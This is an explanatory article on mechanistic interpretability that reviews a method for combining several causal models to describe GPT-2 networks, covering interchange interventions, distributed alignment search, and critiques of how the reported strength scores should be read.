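# Combining causal models to describe neural networks more faithfully

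## How researchers test whether a network implements an algorithm

Mechanistic interpretability is the branch of AI research that tries to reverse engineer trained neural networks into algorithms that a person can follow. A researcher proposes an algorithm, looks for its intermediate steps among the network's internal activations, and tests whether those activations behave as the algorithm predicts. Usually the algorithm predicts the results of many tests but not all of them, and it is hard to judge how much such a partial fit shows. *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks* (Pîslar, Magliacane and Geiger, Conference on Causal Learning and Reasoning, May 2025) proposes using several simple algorithms, each on the inputs where it fits, instead of one algorithm for all inputs. The method builds on a family of intervention tests and has the same weaknesses as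 those tests.

### Causal models and interventions

A causal model is a set of variables, each with a rule, called its mechanism, that computes its value from the values of other variables. *Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2025) gives the general theory, which also allows loops. The models used here are deterministic and have no loops, so the inputs determine every other variable. For example, an algorithm that adds three numbers X, Y and Z can be written as a causal model with one intermediate variable, P = X + Y, and an output, O = P + Z. A neural network is also a causal model, but a very large one, whose variables are the activations of its neurons. Researchers call the algorithm's model the high-level model and propose it as an explanation of the network.

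Matching outputs cannot settle whether the explanation is right. A model that adds Y and Z first returns exactly the same sums as one that adds X and Y first. The two come apart only when someone changes an intermediate value and lets the rest of the computation run. An intervention does this: it replaces a variable's mechanism with a fixed value. The high-level model H is an abstraction of the network N when matched interventions lead to matching results:

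τ(N_i(b)) = H_ω(i)(δ(b))

Here b is an input and i an intervention on the network, while δ, ω and τ translate inputs, interventions and resulting states, respectively, into the algorithm's terms. Intervening on the network and then translating must give the same result as translating first and then intervening on the algorithm.

Most values that one could force on a neuron mean nothing in the algorithm. Geiger, Lu and colleagues (2021), in *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks*, therefore take the values from other inputs. An interchange intervention runs a model on a base input while holding one internal quantity at the value it takes on a second input, the source. Pîslar and colleagues work through a case with base (4, 2, 8), source (3, 9, 7) and the variable P = X + Y. On the base, P is 6 and the output is 14. On the source, P is 12. Putting 12 in place of 6 and leaving Z at 8 changes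 the output to 20. (The paper prints 11 for the sum of 3 and 9, and so arrives at 19.)

The researcher then makes the same swap in the network, running it on "4+2+8=" and replacing the activations thought to carry X + Y with those recorded on "3+9+7=". If the hypothesis about those activations is right, the network should now output 20. If it still outputs 14, the hypothesis has failed for this pair. An output of 20 is only a modest success, because a model that adds Y and Z first also predicts 20 (4 + 16), whereas one that adds X and Z first predicts 12. Researchers need many pairs to tell the candidate models apart.

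### Distributed alignment search

The swap requires an alignment, which pairs each high-level variable with the part of the network thought to represent it. Earlier work paired variables with groups of neurons, testing one group after another. *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (Geiger, Wu and colleagues, 2023) uses a tiny network to show how this can go wrong. The network correctly computes the logical AND of two inputs, coded as 0 and 1, in all four cases. Its weights rotate the input pair by 20 degrees to give two hidden activations. The network then adds these, subtracts 1.8 and answers "true" if the result is positive.

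With the base (0, 1) and the source (1, 1), swapping the first input's value should change the answer to "true". Swapping the first hidden neuron moves its activation from −0.34 to 0.60, so the total becomes 0.60 + 0.94 − 1.8 = −0.26 and the answer stays "false". This swap fails because each neuron holds a mixture of both inputs. The network does implement the algorithm, but in directions that do not line up with single neurons. Rotating the activations back by 20 degrees gives two coordinates that equal the two inputs. Swapping the first coordinate and rotating forward again gives a total of 0.08, which changes the answer to "true".

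Distributed alignment search (DAS), which the same paper introduced, learns such directions from data. The researcher picks a place in the network with n activations and decides how many dimensions, k, to allot to the variable. The object of the search is a matrix R with n rows and k orthonormal columns, that is, columns of length one at right angles to each other. They span a k-dimensional linear subspace of the activations. Training repeats four steps:

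1. Draw a base and a source input, and compute from the high-level model the output that should follow the swap.
2. Run the network on both inputs and record the activations h_base and h_source.
3. Replace h_base with h_base + R Rᵀ(h_source − h_base), and let the network finish its computation from there.
4. Compare the network's output with the predicted one and adjust R by gradient descent.

In step 3, Rᵀ extracts the k coordinates of the difference between the two activation vectors, and R maps them back to the n activations. The result matches the source inside the subspace and the base in every direction orthogonal to it. (Pîslar and colleagues print R and Rᵀ in the opposite order, which does not fit the dimensions they state for R.) Step 4 compares the outputs using the cross-entropy loss, the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gives to the predicted output. The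 network's weights and the high-level model stay frozen. Training changes only R, so it can search for a subspace where the swap already works but cannot teach the network the algorithm.

In one task, a network must decide whether the objects in two pairs are equal in both pairs or unequal in both. DAS found an alignment under which the network agreed perfectly with a model that first computes whether each pair is equal, while the best brute-force alignment with groups of neurons reached 60% agreement. Both figures come from training data.

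### What a partial score means

These percentages are interchange intervention accuracy (IIA), the share of tested base–source pairs for which the network and the high-level model give the same output after the swap. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux, Maniu and colleagues, 2025) describes an IIA of 100% as meaning that every intervention has the same effect in both, though in practice this covers only the interventions that researchers ran.

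A subspace can reach 100% IIA for a variable without representing that variable. In their second experiment, Geiger and colleagues fine-tuned the language model BERT to judge whether one sentence follows from another that differs by a single word. DAS found a subspace with 100% IIA for a variable that records whether one word entails the other, as "dog" entails "mammal". But a second rotation, trained inside that subspace, split it almost perfectly into parts that carry the identities of the two words. BERT had stored the words separately and had not yet represented the relation between them there. The same check on the equality task gave a result near chance, which suggests that the network trained on that task does represent equality itself.

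Another difficulty is interpreting scores below 100%. On a yes-or-no task, a useless alignment can score 50%, so 70% is a weak result. Pîslar and colleagues ask the more basic question of whether an explanation with 70% IIA is mostly right or could be misleading altogether. We can't tell from the score alone, because very different networks can produce it. Suppose one network follows the algorithm on 84% of inputs, and swaps succeed exactly when base and source both come from that group. Its IIA is 0.84 × 0.84, or about 70%. Now suppose that in another network every swap has a 30% chance of failing, whatever the inputs. Its IIA is also 70%, but the algorithm doesn't hold on any sizeable group of inputs.

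In 2021 Geiger and colleagues looked for the inputs on which a high-level model fits a network perfectly. They studied networks trained on sentence pairs with many quantifiers and negations, and used a high-level model that works out the logical relation between matching phrases. They sampled 1,000 examples that a network answered correctly and ran the swap on all one million ordered pairs. They then drew a graph with the examples as nodes and joined two nodes when the swap succeeded in both directions. If a set of nodes are all joined to one another, which is called a clique, the high-level model is an exact abstraction of the network on those inputs. They reported the size of the largest clique as the result.

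They also required at least one pair in the clique to be "impactful", meaning that according to the high-level model the swap should change the output. Otherwise a clique might consist entirely of pairs whose swaps should leave the output unchanged, and activations that play no part in the computation would easily pass that test. The condition excludes only this extreme, since one impactful pair is enough for a clique of hundreds. Under this condition, a BERT model with 88% accuracy on the task had cliques of significant size for almost every variable, while those of a weaker network with 46% accuracy were much smaller.

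Pîslar and colleagues find this evaluation too rigid, because one failed swap disqualifies a whole set of inputs. A standard calculation for random graphs shows that if 99% of swaps succeed and the failures fall at random, the largest clique among 1,000 inputs will almost certainly hold fewer than 250 of them. At a 70% success rate, it will hold about fifteen. A nearly perfect explanation with a little noise can therefore appear to cover less than a quarter of the inputs. Pîslar and colleagues instead accept a group of inputs once its average success rate reaches a chosen threshold, and they try other algorithms on the remaining inputs.

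### Are learned alignments evidence?

All of these scores depend on an alignment that an optimiser found by searching for high scores. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, argue that such a search can create the effect it is supposed to detect. Their smallest example is a network that copies its input x to its output through three hidden units with values (x, 0, x) and output weights 0, 2 and 1. The first unit varies with the input but has no connection to the output. The second, which they call dormant, would affect the output but is always zero. The third carries x to the output. With base input 1 and source input 5, swapping the component along the diagonal between the first two units changes the hidden values from (1, 0, 1) to (3, 2, 1). The output becomes 2 × 2 + 1 = 5, the same as if the swap had replaced the third unit, but the change comes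 from variation in the disconnected unit activating the dormant one.

They report the same pattern in GPT-2 small, a 2019 language model. They gave it unfinished sentences that introduce two people, such as Mary and John, and stop just before naming the person John gives something to, so the right next word is "Mary". DAS found a direction in one of the model's MLP layers (blocks that process each word position separately) that seemed to carry the order of the two names. Swapping activations along this direction removed 46.7% of the model's preference for the right name over the wrong one. The figure dropped to 13.5% when they removed the part of the direction that cannot affect the output, and swapping the entire layer's activations slightly strengthened the preference for the right name.

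In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) accept the algebra but reject the word "illusion". The same diagnostic removes 80% of the effect when applied to the toy network's third unit, which actually produces the output, so it would also rule out a sound direction. They also point out that the swap in GPT-2 flipped the model's answer in only 4.2% of cases, which they count as a failure to find any structure. In a further experiment, Makelov and colleagues had trained directions on a single pair of facts, such as the locations of the Eiffel Tower and the Colosseum. Wu and colleagues object that DAS needs many training examples and a separate test set.

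The reply is persuasive on IIA, because nobody would accept an alignment that scores 4%. Makelov and colleagues respond that several components often share a task, so a shift of half the preference matters even when the answer stays the same. But the two groups nearly agree about the residual stream, the running total to which every layer adds its output and from which later layers read. A direction for name order in the residual stream flipped the answer in 74.8% of cases in one study and scored about 70% in the other, and it kept most of its effect under the diagnostic. Makelov and colleagues consider this location less prone to the problem because earlier components cannot send their signals around it. Pîslar and colleagues place their alignments in the residual stream, so the objection applies less to their work than to work on MLP layers.

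A more general challenge comes from Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*. DAS rotates the activations before it swaps. Nothing in the definition of abstraction demands a rotation, and any reversible map would do. They prove that with no limit on the map, every algorithm for a task is an abstraction of every network that solves the task. The proof assumes that:

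- the possible inputs are countable;
- different inputs always produce different activations, at every layer;
- at every layer, some setting of the activations produces each possible output;
- the network has room to lay out the algorithm's variables in their order.

Roughly, if the activations identify the input, a complicated enough map can carry out the algorithm itself by decoding the input, computing the algorithm's output after the swap, and choosing activations that make the network produce that output.

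The experiments go further than the theorem because they include networks that cannot do the task. With a flexible non-linear map, language models with random weights reached 100% IIA on the task with the two names. But the non-linear map failed when the names in the test set differed from those in training, so testing on unfamiliar inputs can expose at least some of these empty alignments.

Restricting the map to linear subspaces, as DAS does, blocks the construction in the proof. It also matters in practice. In experiments by Sutter and colleagues, linear maps came close to perfect IIA only once the language model was fully trained, and their scores rose roughly as the model learned the task. Scores should follow training in this way if they measure the network rather than the map.

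Restricting the map to be linear assumes that networks store information linearly, so a low score may only mean that the network stores the variable non-linearly. Linear maps can also overfit. Sutter and colleagues sometimes found linear maps with a higher IIA than the network's own accuracy, a sign that the map had learned part of the task. In 2023, Geiger and colleagues ran DAS on networks with random weights and saw no effect in small ones, but IIA rose above chance once the hidden layer was far larger than the input. The restriction also does not single out one explanation. In the three-unit network, the working unit and the diagonal through the other two are both linear directions and both pass every swap, so IIA gives no reason to prefer either.

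## How several causal models are combined and assigned to inputs

Pîslar and colleagues build one causal model out of several simpler ones. They start from high-level models M_1, …, M_k that share their input and output variables but have separate intermediate variables. They also divide the possible inputs into cells Δ_1, …, Δ_k, one per model, so that each input lies in exactly one cell. The combined model keeps the intermediate variables of every model. If V is an intermediate variable of M_j with mechanism F_V, its mechanism in the combined model is

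G_V(v) = F_V(v) if the input lies in Δ_j, and ∅ otherwise.

Here v is the setting of the other variables, and ∅ is a null value that marks V as inactive. The output variable also switches, following the output rule of M_j on inputs in Δ_j.

Their illustration uses the sum of three whole numbers from 1 to 10. When X ≤ 3 the combined model adds X and Y first, when 3 < X ≤ 6 it adds Y and Z first, and when X > 6 it computes the whole sum in one step. One input from each cell gives these values:

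| Input (X, Y, Z) | X + Y | Y + Z | X + Y + Z | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 5, 4) | 7 | ∅ | ∅ | 7 + 4 = 11 |
| (5, 3, 8) | ∅ | 11 | ∅ | 5 + 11 = 16 |
| (9, 3, 6) | ∅ | ∅ | 18 | 18 |

The combined model runs only one of its causal models on each input, and the input alone determines which one. It is therefore not a probabilistic mixture of the models.

The combined model switches between causal models by input because a network's layers need not line up with the steps of an algorithm. At a given layer, the network may already hold X + Y for some inputs but still hold X and Y separately for others. A combined model can describe this by assigning a different model to each group of inputs, but it can't describe a network that partly does both on the same input. The rule about the size of X is only an illustration. In practice, the method builds its cells from test results, so a cell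 is a list of inputs that may have no obvious property in common.

### Strength and faithfulness

The one-step model in the last row of the table is the trivial model. Its only intermediate variable is the final answer, so it predicts that every swap will produce the source's answer. If a researcher swaps all the activations of a layer, this has to happen in any network that solves the task, because the later layers have nothing else to work from. The trivial model therefore fits but explains nothing about how the network reaches the answer. (When the swap covers only a subspace, success is no longer automatic, but Pîslar and colleagues still treat the trivial model as perfectly accurate.)

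Strength is the share of inputs outside the trivial model's cell. If M_k is the trivial model, then

strength = 1 − |Δ_k| / |inputs|.

In the illustration, 400 of the 1,000 possible inputs have X > 6, so the strength is 0.6. Assigning every input to the trivial model gives perfect faithfulness but a strength of 0, while assigning every input to one of the other models gives a strength of 1 at whatever IIA that model reaches. The researcher chooses a faithfulness threshold λ, the lowest IIA a model may have on its cell, and the method looks for the greatest strength at that threshold.

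Graded scores existed before this method. Wu, Geiger and colleagues called IIA "a graded measure of abstraction" in *Interpretability at Scale* (2023). In 2021, Geiger and colleagues used a clique method to measure the share of inputs that an explanation covers, but only for perfect agreement. Pîslar and colleagues measure this share at any chosen IIA and let several models contribute to it.

Strength counts inputs regardless of how much a model explains about them. In some candidate models, an intermediate variable only copies an input, such as P = X, and the output rule does all the addition. If such a model fits, the layer still carries X in a usable form. This is much less informative than learning that the network has already added X and Y, but each input adds the same amount to strength in both cases.

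### Building the cells

The method begins with an evaluation graph for each non-trivial model. The nodes are the inputs, 1,000 of them in the addition task. Using the alignment that DAS has already found for the model, the researchers run both swaps between every pair of inputs, with each input serving once as base and once as source. The edge between the two gets a weight of 1 if both swaps succeed, 0.5 if one does and 0 if neither does. This takes 999,000 swaps per model. The IIA of a graph with n nodes, or of any part of it, is its average edge weight:

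IIA = 2 × (sum of edge weights) / (n(n − 1)).

If an input has no edges of positive weight, the model does not explain it at all, and another model may explain it better.

The next task is to find large sets of inputs whose IIA reaches λ. At λ = 1 this means looking for the largest clique, a problem that Li, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Bucketing the Good Apples*, describe as NP-hard, meaning that nobody knows an efficient method for all cases. Pîslar and colleagues use a greedy algorithm instead:

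1. For each model, take the inputs that have no cell yet and sort them by degree, from the best connected in that model's graph to the worst.
2. Go down the list, adding inputs to a set as long as the set's IIA stays at or above λ.
3. Compare the models' sets, keep the model with the largest one, and make that set its cell.
4. Remove those inputs from the graphs and start again. Stop when no inputs remain or when no model can take any of the rest, which then go to the trivial model.

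An example in the paper's appendix has eight inputs, two models and λ = 0.4. In the better model's graph, the edge weights add up to 8 over 28 pairs, giving an IIA of 0.29. This is below λ, so the model cannot be assigned all eight inputs. The inputs in order of degree are 1, 7, 4, 5, 3, 2, 8 and 6. The algorithm assigns the model inputs 1, 7, 4, 5 and 2, which have an IIA of 0.45. The other model's graph has no edges among the remaining inputs 3, 6 and 8, so these go to the trivial model. The result is therefore the better model restricted to five of the eight inputs, and 62% of the inputs count as explained.

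Pîslar and colleagues describe the algorithm in the main text, in pseudocode and in this example, and the three descriptions differ. In the main text, the algorithm adds nodes to a set until the next one would give an IIA that "exceeds" λ, which taken literally would end the search when the fit became too good. In the pseudocode, the IIA has to be at or above λ, which must be the intended rule. The search also stops at the first unsuitable input in the main text, whereas in the example it skips input 3 and then accepts input 2.

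The example also starts from the graph with the highest IIA, not the one with the largest set, and this choice can matter. Suppose that λ = 1 and that 99% of one model's swaps succeed, with failures at random. As with the random graphs discussed earlier, its largest perfect set will almost certainly hold fewer than 250 of 1,000 inputs. Another model fits perfectly on 500 inputs but fails in every swap that involves any other input, so its IIA is about 25%. The highest-IIA rule would start with the first model, and the largest-set rule with the second. Under the largest-set rule, a combination can never be weaker than its strongest member, because it begins with that member's set and only adds to it. Some advantage for combined models is therefore built in, and only the size of the gain is informative.

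The pseudocode also departs from the definition, which gives each model only one cell. Each round of the loop considers every model, including those that already have a cell. Suppose a model's swaps always succeed within each of two groups of 100 inputs and always fail between them. The loop can accept both groups at λ = 1, yet the model's IIA on all 200 inputs is only about 50%. Choosing a model repeatedly would also inflate strength. Even if a model's swaps fail at random, they will all happen to succeed on many small sets of inputs, and the loop could keep accepting these sets until few inputs remained. Pîslar and colleagues report strengths well below 100% for single models at λ = 1, which suggests that each model got only one cell in their experiments.

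Sorting by degree can make the algorithm miss a large set. For example, one input might fit with 200 others that don't fit with one another, while a separate group of 100 inputs all fit together. The first input has a degree of 200 and each member of the group has a degree of 99, so at λ = 1 the search starts from the first input, rejects the whole group and ends with a set of two. The algorithm may therefore find a lower strength than the alignments allow.

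Averaging can also raise strength, because λ applies to the average IIA and sets no minimum for any single input. If 90 inputs fit perfectly with one another and ten more fail in every swap, the 100 together still have an IIA of 0.81. At λ = 0.8, the algorithm can therefore count all 100 as explained, including the ten that always fail. Only λ = 1 rules this out completely, because every swap must then succeed.

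### Swaps between cells

The evaluation graphs cover every pair of inputs, but a combined model's score uses only pairs within the same cell. In the illustration with three ranges of X, the base and source inputs fall in different cells in two thirds of all pairs. The strength of 60% is based on only the 18% of pairs in which both inputs fall in the same one of the two non-trivial cells.

For many of the other swaps, the combined model makes no prediction that can be scored. Suppose the base is (2, 5, 4) and the source is (5, 3, 8). The combined model adds X and Y first on the base, so the natural test is to swap X + Y. But this variable is inactive on the source, so the swap replaces 7 with ∅ and the output becomes ∅ + 4, which has no value. The network still produces an answer, because its activations on "5+3+8=" have some values in the subspace for X + Y. The model that always adds X and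 Y first would predict 8 + 4 = 12. That model's evaluation graph records whether the network outputs 12, but the combined model's score excludes this result.

Swapping Y + Z between the same two inputs does give a prediction. The variable is 11 on the source, but the base's output rule does not use it, so the output should stay at 11, the correct sum for the base. The evaluation does not check such predictions either.

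These omissions can hide a wrong explanation. Li and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-2 small to evaluate a logical expression of the form "(A and B) or C". They then deliberately aligned a variable for the final answer with an early place in the network, and the overall IIA was about 0.78. The inputs split into two groups, with high IIA within each and low IIA between them. In one group "A and B" was always false, so the answer was the same as C, and a place that carried only C could not be distinguished from one that carried the answer. In the other group "A and B" was always true, so the answer was true whatever C was, and no swap within the group should change it. If IIA were measured only within the two groups, the alignment would look almost perfect, even though this part of the network carried C and not the answer.

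### Separately learned alignments

To align a combined model, Pîslar and colleagues reuse the subspace that DAS found for each original model. These subspaces were trained separately, before the inputs were divided into cells, so each was also trained on inputs later assigned to other models. A subspace trained only on its own model's cell might fit that cell better, so the reported strengths may be too low in this respect.

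The larger problem is that nothing prevents the subspaces from overlapping. In the standard definitions that Sutter and colleagues set out, each high-level variable has its own part of the network, and these parts must not overlap. If they do, changing one variable can change another. For example, suppose two activations have the values 3 and 1, one variable depends on the first activation, and another depends on their sum. Changing the first activation from 3 to 7 also changes the sum from 4 to 8. In a combined model, by contrast, the two are separate variables, and an intervention can set either one without changing the other.

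Such an overlap would not show up in the scores, because only one model is active in each cell and the evaluation swaps only that model's variable. Overlap might reflect how the network works, since a network could use the same directions for X + Y on some inputs and for Y + Z on others. But in the combined model, X + Y has to be null outside its cell. A full translation from the network to the combined model would therefore have to read from the activations whether the variable is active, as well as its value. DAS does not train for detecting whether the variable is active, and the evaluation does not test it.

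### What a small cell can rule out

Restricting a causal model to some inputs removes tests that might have refuted it. In the extreme case, where base and source are always the same input, IIA is ordinary accuracy, as Geiger and colleagues point out in their general theory of causal abstraction.

A post on the forum LessWrong, *A small foundational puzzle for causal theories of mechanistic interpretability*, shows how two inputs can be too few to test a causal model. The underlying model has two input variables, X1 and X2. It passes X1 through an intermediate step to the output, and X2 has no effect. If the only inputs considered are (0, 0) and (1, 1), a high-level model that treats X2 as the cause passes every test, including interventions on the intermediate step. It fails only on inputs outside this set, such as (1, 0), where it predicts 0 but the output is 1. A commenter proposed that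 the explanation should state its condition, X1 = X2. The reply was that this would make the predictions correct without making the explanation a good account of the mechanism.

The same thing can happen in the addition task. Let (x, y, z) be the base and (x′, y′, z′) the source. Swapping X + Y should give x′ + y′ + z, and swapping Y + Z should give x + y′ + z′. These predictions are equal whenever x − z = x′ − z′. This is true of about 7% of pairs over all 1,000 inputs, so most swaps can help distinguish the two models. In a cell where X always equals Z, it is true of every pair, so a subspace that passes every test for one variable also passes every test for the other.

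Cells full of easy tests are a particular concern because the algorithm looks for inputs on which swaps succeed. Swapping a subspace that has no effect on the network's output leaves the answer unchanged, which is the right result whenever base and source agree on the variable in question. For the model with P = X, the 100 inputs with X = 1 therefore form a perfect cell. If the subspaces for Y and Z also have no effect, the algorithm can add another 90 inputs with Y = 1 and then 81 with Z = 1. Together, the three alignments reach a strength of 27% at 100% IIA, even though none of their subspaces affects the output. When the variables can only be true or false, one such alignment can cover half the inputs and two can cover three quarters.

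Li and colleagues found a similar pattern in a pretrained language model, Llama-3.1-8B. They searched for a subspace that encodes the language spoken in a city separately from other facts about the city. Its IIA on held-out data was 14.3%, but it reached about 98% in two cells, one made up almost entirely of English-speaking cities and the other of Spanish-speaking ones. Nearly every swap within the English cell should leave the answer as English, so success there is weak evidence that the subspace encodes language.

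Unlike the clique method, the algorithm does not require even one pair whose swap should change the output. A stricter test would score only such swaps, so a subspace with no effect on the network would score zero.

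## What the two experiments on GPT-2 small found

Pîslar and colleagues tested their method on two small tasks: adding three numbers and working out whether a short logical expression is true. For each task, they fine-tuned a copy of the 12-layer GPT-2 small until it got every answer right. Each fine-tuned network picks one answer from a fixed list instead of predicting the next word.

The tasks are small enough for researchers to list the plausible algorithms and run the swap on every pair of inputs, but this also means the network has little need to generalise. Each fine-tuning run used 2,560 examples, while the addition task has only 1,000 possible inputs and the logic task has 64. Training probably covered nearly all of them, so the network's perfect accuracy does not show whether it learned a procedure or memorised some of the answers.

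### Adding three numbers

The prompts have the form "4+2+8=", with whole numbers from 1 to 10. Pîslar and colleagues compared seven high-level models, each with one intermediate variable P:

- In the X, Y and Z models, P copies one number and the output rule does all the adding.
- In the X + Y, Y + Z and X + Z models, P is the sum of two numbers and the output rule adds the third.
- In the trivial model, P is the sum of all three.

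For each model and each layer, they ran DAS on the residual stream at all six positions of the prompt (three numbers, two plus signs and the equals sign), a total of 6 × 768 = 4,608 activations. Subspaces of 64, 128 and 256 dimensions gave similar results, and they plotted those for 256. Each search used 256,000 base–source pairs, about a quarter of the one million that 1,000 inputs can form.

Through layer 4, the X, Y and Z models all had high IIA, which suggests that the network still held the three numbers separately. At layer 11, only the trivial model fitted. In between, the scores changed gradually, and every model except the trivial one fitted only partly.

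Of the three models that add a pair first, X + Y had the highest IIA. Pîslar and colleagues think this is probably because of causal attention, which lets each position in GPT-2 use information only from itself and earlier positions. The network can start computing X + Y at the position of Y, but it can't start computing a sum that includes Z before the position of Z.

The trivial model fitted perfectly at every layer, even the early ones where the network had apparently not added anything yet, because a swap can move X, Y and Z together while they are still stored separately. Similarly, a subspace that stores X and Y separately passes every test for X + Y. BERT's separately stored words passed the tests for entailment in this way. When a model fits well, it therefore also matters which other models fail.

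The table lists the models that should fit in each case if one subspace can hold several separate numbers, as the trivial model's early scores suggest.

| What the layer holds | Models that should fit |
|---|---|
| X, Y and Z separately | All seven |
| X + Y, and Z | X + Y, Z, trivial |
| Y + Z, and X | Y + Z, X, trivial |
| X + Z, and Y | X + Z, Y, trivial |
| Only X + Y + Z | Trivial |

Between layers 4 and 11, the X + Y model and the Z model had higher IIA than the other non-trivial models, as expected if these layers hold X + Y and Z. If the layers had kept all three numbers separate, the X model and the Y model should have done as well as the Z model. The results are therefore reasonable evidence that the network tends to add X and Y first, even though no single non-trivial model describes these layers well.

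### Layer 7 at four thresholds

Pîslar and colleagues then took layer 7, in the middle of the transition, and assigned inputs to models at faithfulness thresholds of 1, 0.95, 0.9 and 0.8. They compared single models with several combinations: the X or Y model with X + Y, the Z model with Y + Z, the Z model with X + Z, and all the non-trivial models together. At thresholds from 0.9 to 1, the combinations were stronger than their members, and the full combination was the strongest, but at 0.8 the advantage disappeared. They plot the strengths as curves but give no numbers for this task in the text.

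Because the algorithm guarantees that a combination is at least as strong as its best member, only the size of the gain matters. The gain shrinks at 0.8 because a single model can then include inputs that fit it badly.

Even a large gain would leave some doubt about what the network is doing. Suppose that adding the X model to the X + Y model brings in 100 more inputs. If layer 7 had not started adding on these inputs, X and Y would still be separate, and a good alignment for X + Y should have covered them too. So either the network has already added Y and Z on these inputs, or the subspace that DAS found for X + Y misses some inputs that a better one would cover. The strengths don't distinguish between these explanations. They also don't show whether the network switches between states from one input to the next or blends them on every input.

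### Evaluating logical expressions

The inputs in the second task have the form OP1(OP2(X) B OP3(Y)). X and Y are each true or false, B is AND or OR, and each of the three operators either negates what follows or leaves it unchanged. Six choices with two options each give 64 inputs.

Pîslar and colleagues considered two algorithms. Direct evaluation works from the inside out: it computes X′ = OP2(X) and Y′ = OP3(Y), joins them to get Q = X′ B Y′, and applies OP1 to Q. The other algorithm uses De Morgan's laws, which turn the negation of an AND into an OR of negations, and the reverse. For example, NOT (NOT X AND Y) becomes X OR NOT Y. This algorithm applies OP1 to each part first, giving V = OP1(X′) and W = OP1(Y′), and exchanges AND and OR if OP1 is a negation. It then joins V and W. (The main text of the paper names OP3 as the operator that moves inwards, but the definitions in the appendix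 use OP1, which is correct.)

Each intermediate variable and each of the six inputs has its own high-level model, which makes 12 models besides the trivial one. The prompt has 15 tokens, so DAS searched for a 256-dimensional subspace among 15 × 768 = 11,520 activations. The matrix R has almost three million entries, and DAS trained it on 4,096 base–source pairs, which is the number of ordered pairs that 64 inputs can form, counting each input paired with itself. Overfitting is a serious possibility, and the evaluation graph cannot show it because the graph covers every pair of inputs, including those used in training.

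Pîslar and colleagues analysed layer 10 because the models' scores began to separate there, with the X model having a lower IIA than the X′ model. At 100% faithfulness, no single model covered more than 50% of the inputs. Combining the X′ model with either the X or the OP2 model raised coverage to 75%. The OP2 and V models each covered less than 50% alone but 88% together. At a threshold of 0.8, every model and every combination covered all 64 inputs.

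### What a swap with no effect would score

Judging these percentages requires knowing what an alignment with no causal content would score. Pîslar and colleagues don't report this baseline, so the baseline figures below are calculated from the definitions of their models. Because these figures aren't from the paper, they are worth rechecking, which for the logic task takes only a list of the 64 inputs.

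Suppose that swapping the subspace aligned with X′ never changes the network's output. The swap then succeeds whenever the high-level model also predicts no change. The high-level model predicts a change only if the base and source differ in X′ and the base's Y′ doesn't determine the output by itself. Y′ can do so because "false AND anything" is false and "true OR anything" is true. Each condition holds half the time, so the high-level model predicts a change in about a quarter of ordered pairs, and the swap has an IIA of about 75%.

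The inert alignment also does well at 100% faithfulness, covering 32 of the 64 inputs (50%). Y′ determines the output for these inputs, so swaps among them should never change the output. The greedy algorithm would find this set because these inputs have the highest degrees in the graph.

Suppose the alignment for the X model is also inert. X is true for 16 of the remaining 32 inputs and false for the other 16. Swapping X for an identical value should change nothing, so the X model can cover either group. This brings the total to 48 inputs, or 75%. The total is the same with OP2 in place of X, or V in place of X′.

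| Models, at λ = 1 | Strength in the experiment | Strength if every alignment is inert |
|---|---|---|
| One of X, OP2, X′ or V | 50% or less | 50% |
| X′ with X or OP2 | 75% | 75% |
| V with OP2 | 88% | 75% |

Two alignments with no effect on the network would thus produce exactly the same rise from 50% to 75%. By itself, the rise is not evidence of causal content, but it does not show that the alignments were inert either. The "impactful" condition that Geiger and colleagues set in 2021 would have ruled out inert alignments, because they fail every swap that should change the output. The algorithm for combined models has no such condition.

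The 88% figure is eight inputs above the inert baseline, but a different pair of empty alignments could score even higher. Suppose the subspace aligned with V carries only the final answer, so that swapping it always produces the source's answer. On the 32 inputs where Y does not determine the answer, the final answer equals V, so swaps among them always give the predicted output. An inert alignment for OP2 covers the other 32 inputs. Together, the two alignments would reach a strength of 100% at 100% IIA. Mistaking the final answer for V in this way is the reverse of the mistake that Li and colleagues set up deliberately, in which they aligned the final answer with a place that carried only one part of the expression.

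The results at the 0.8 threshold are better evidence that the alignments had some content, even though the combinations have no advantage there. If a single model covers all 64 inputs at this threshold, its IIA over all pairs must be at least 80%. An inert alignment for X, OP2, X′ or V would reach only about 75%, and an alignment for V that carried only the answer would reach about 62%. The alignments therefore cannot have been completely inert, and the one for V cannot have carried only the answer. But the margin over an inert alignment may be as small as five percentage points, and overfitting could account for some of it.

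Alignments with at least 80% IIA overall cover no more inputs at 100% faithfulness than an inert one. This is because an inert swap fails only in predictable places, which leaves a large set of inputs with no failures. A subspace that carries some of the right information can change the output when it should not, and at λ = 1 even one such failure keeps two inputs out of the same cell. So in this task, an alignment that does nothing can cover more inputs at the strictest threshold than one that is partly right.

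The 88% is weak evidence that the network uses De Morgan's laws, even though V appears only in the De Morgan algorithm. The two algorithms predict different outputs from swapping V and swapping X′ only when base and source differ in OP1 and the base's Y′ does not already determine the output, which is true of about a quarter of pairs. The difference between 75% and 88% is also only eight inputs, in one fine-tuned network.

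Addition is a better test because its answers have many possible values and one number rarely determines the result. An inert alignment for the X model, as in the earlier example with P = X, covers only 10% of inputs at 100% faithfulness. Coverage is also 10% for the X + Y model, since ten pairs of X and Y sum to 11 and each pair can occur with ten values of Z. Lowering the faithfulness threshold to 0.8 raises an inert alignment's coverage only to about 11%. An alignment that carries only the final answer also covers 10% of inputs at 100% faithfulness.

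In this task, two alignments of the kind that Pîslar and colleagues combined would cover 19% of inputs at 100% faithfulness even if both did nothing. Alignments for all six non-trivial models would together cover just under half, even if none of them did anything. The plotted strengths at layer 7 are therefore evidence of causal content if they lie well above 10% for a single model, 19% for a pair, and almost 50% for all six.

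## How later work finds the input subsets and blends mechanisms

Pîslar and colleagues choose cells from an evaluation graph and then measure strength and IIA on the same graph. In their two tasks the graph contains every possible input, so the strengths are correct for those inputs. But they are a weak test of the explanation, because the algorithm picks each cell for its successful swaps and leaves no unused swaps to check the choice against. The method also has no rule for assigning new inputs to cells. Each cell is a list of inputs, so if the addition task grew to include numbers up to 20, "15+2+8=" would not be in any cell.

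Another problem is that a middling IIA has more than one possible explanation. Pîslar and colleagues conclude from the scores at GPT-2's middle layers that the network represents different quantities for different inputs. It could instead represent several quantities on every input and combine them.

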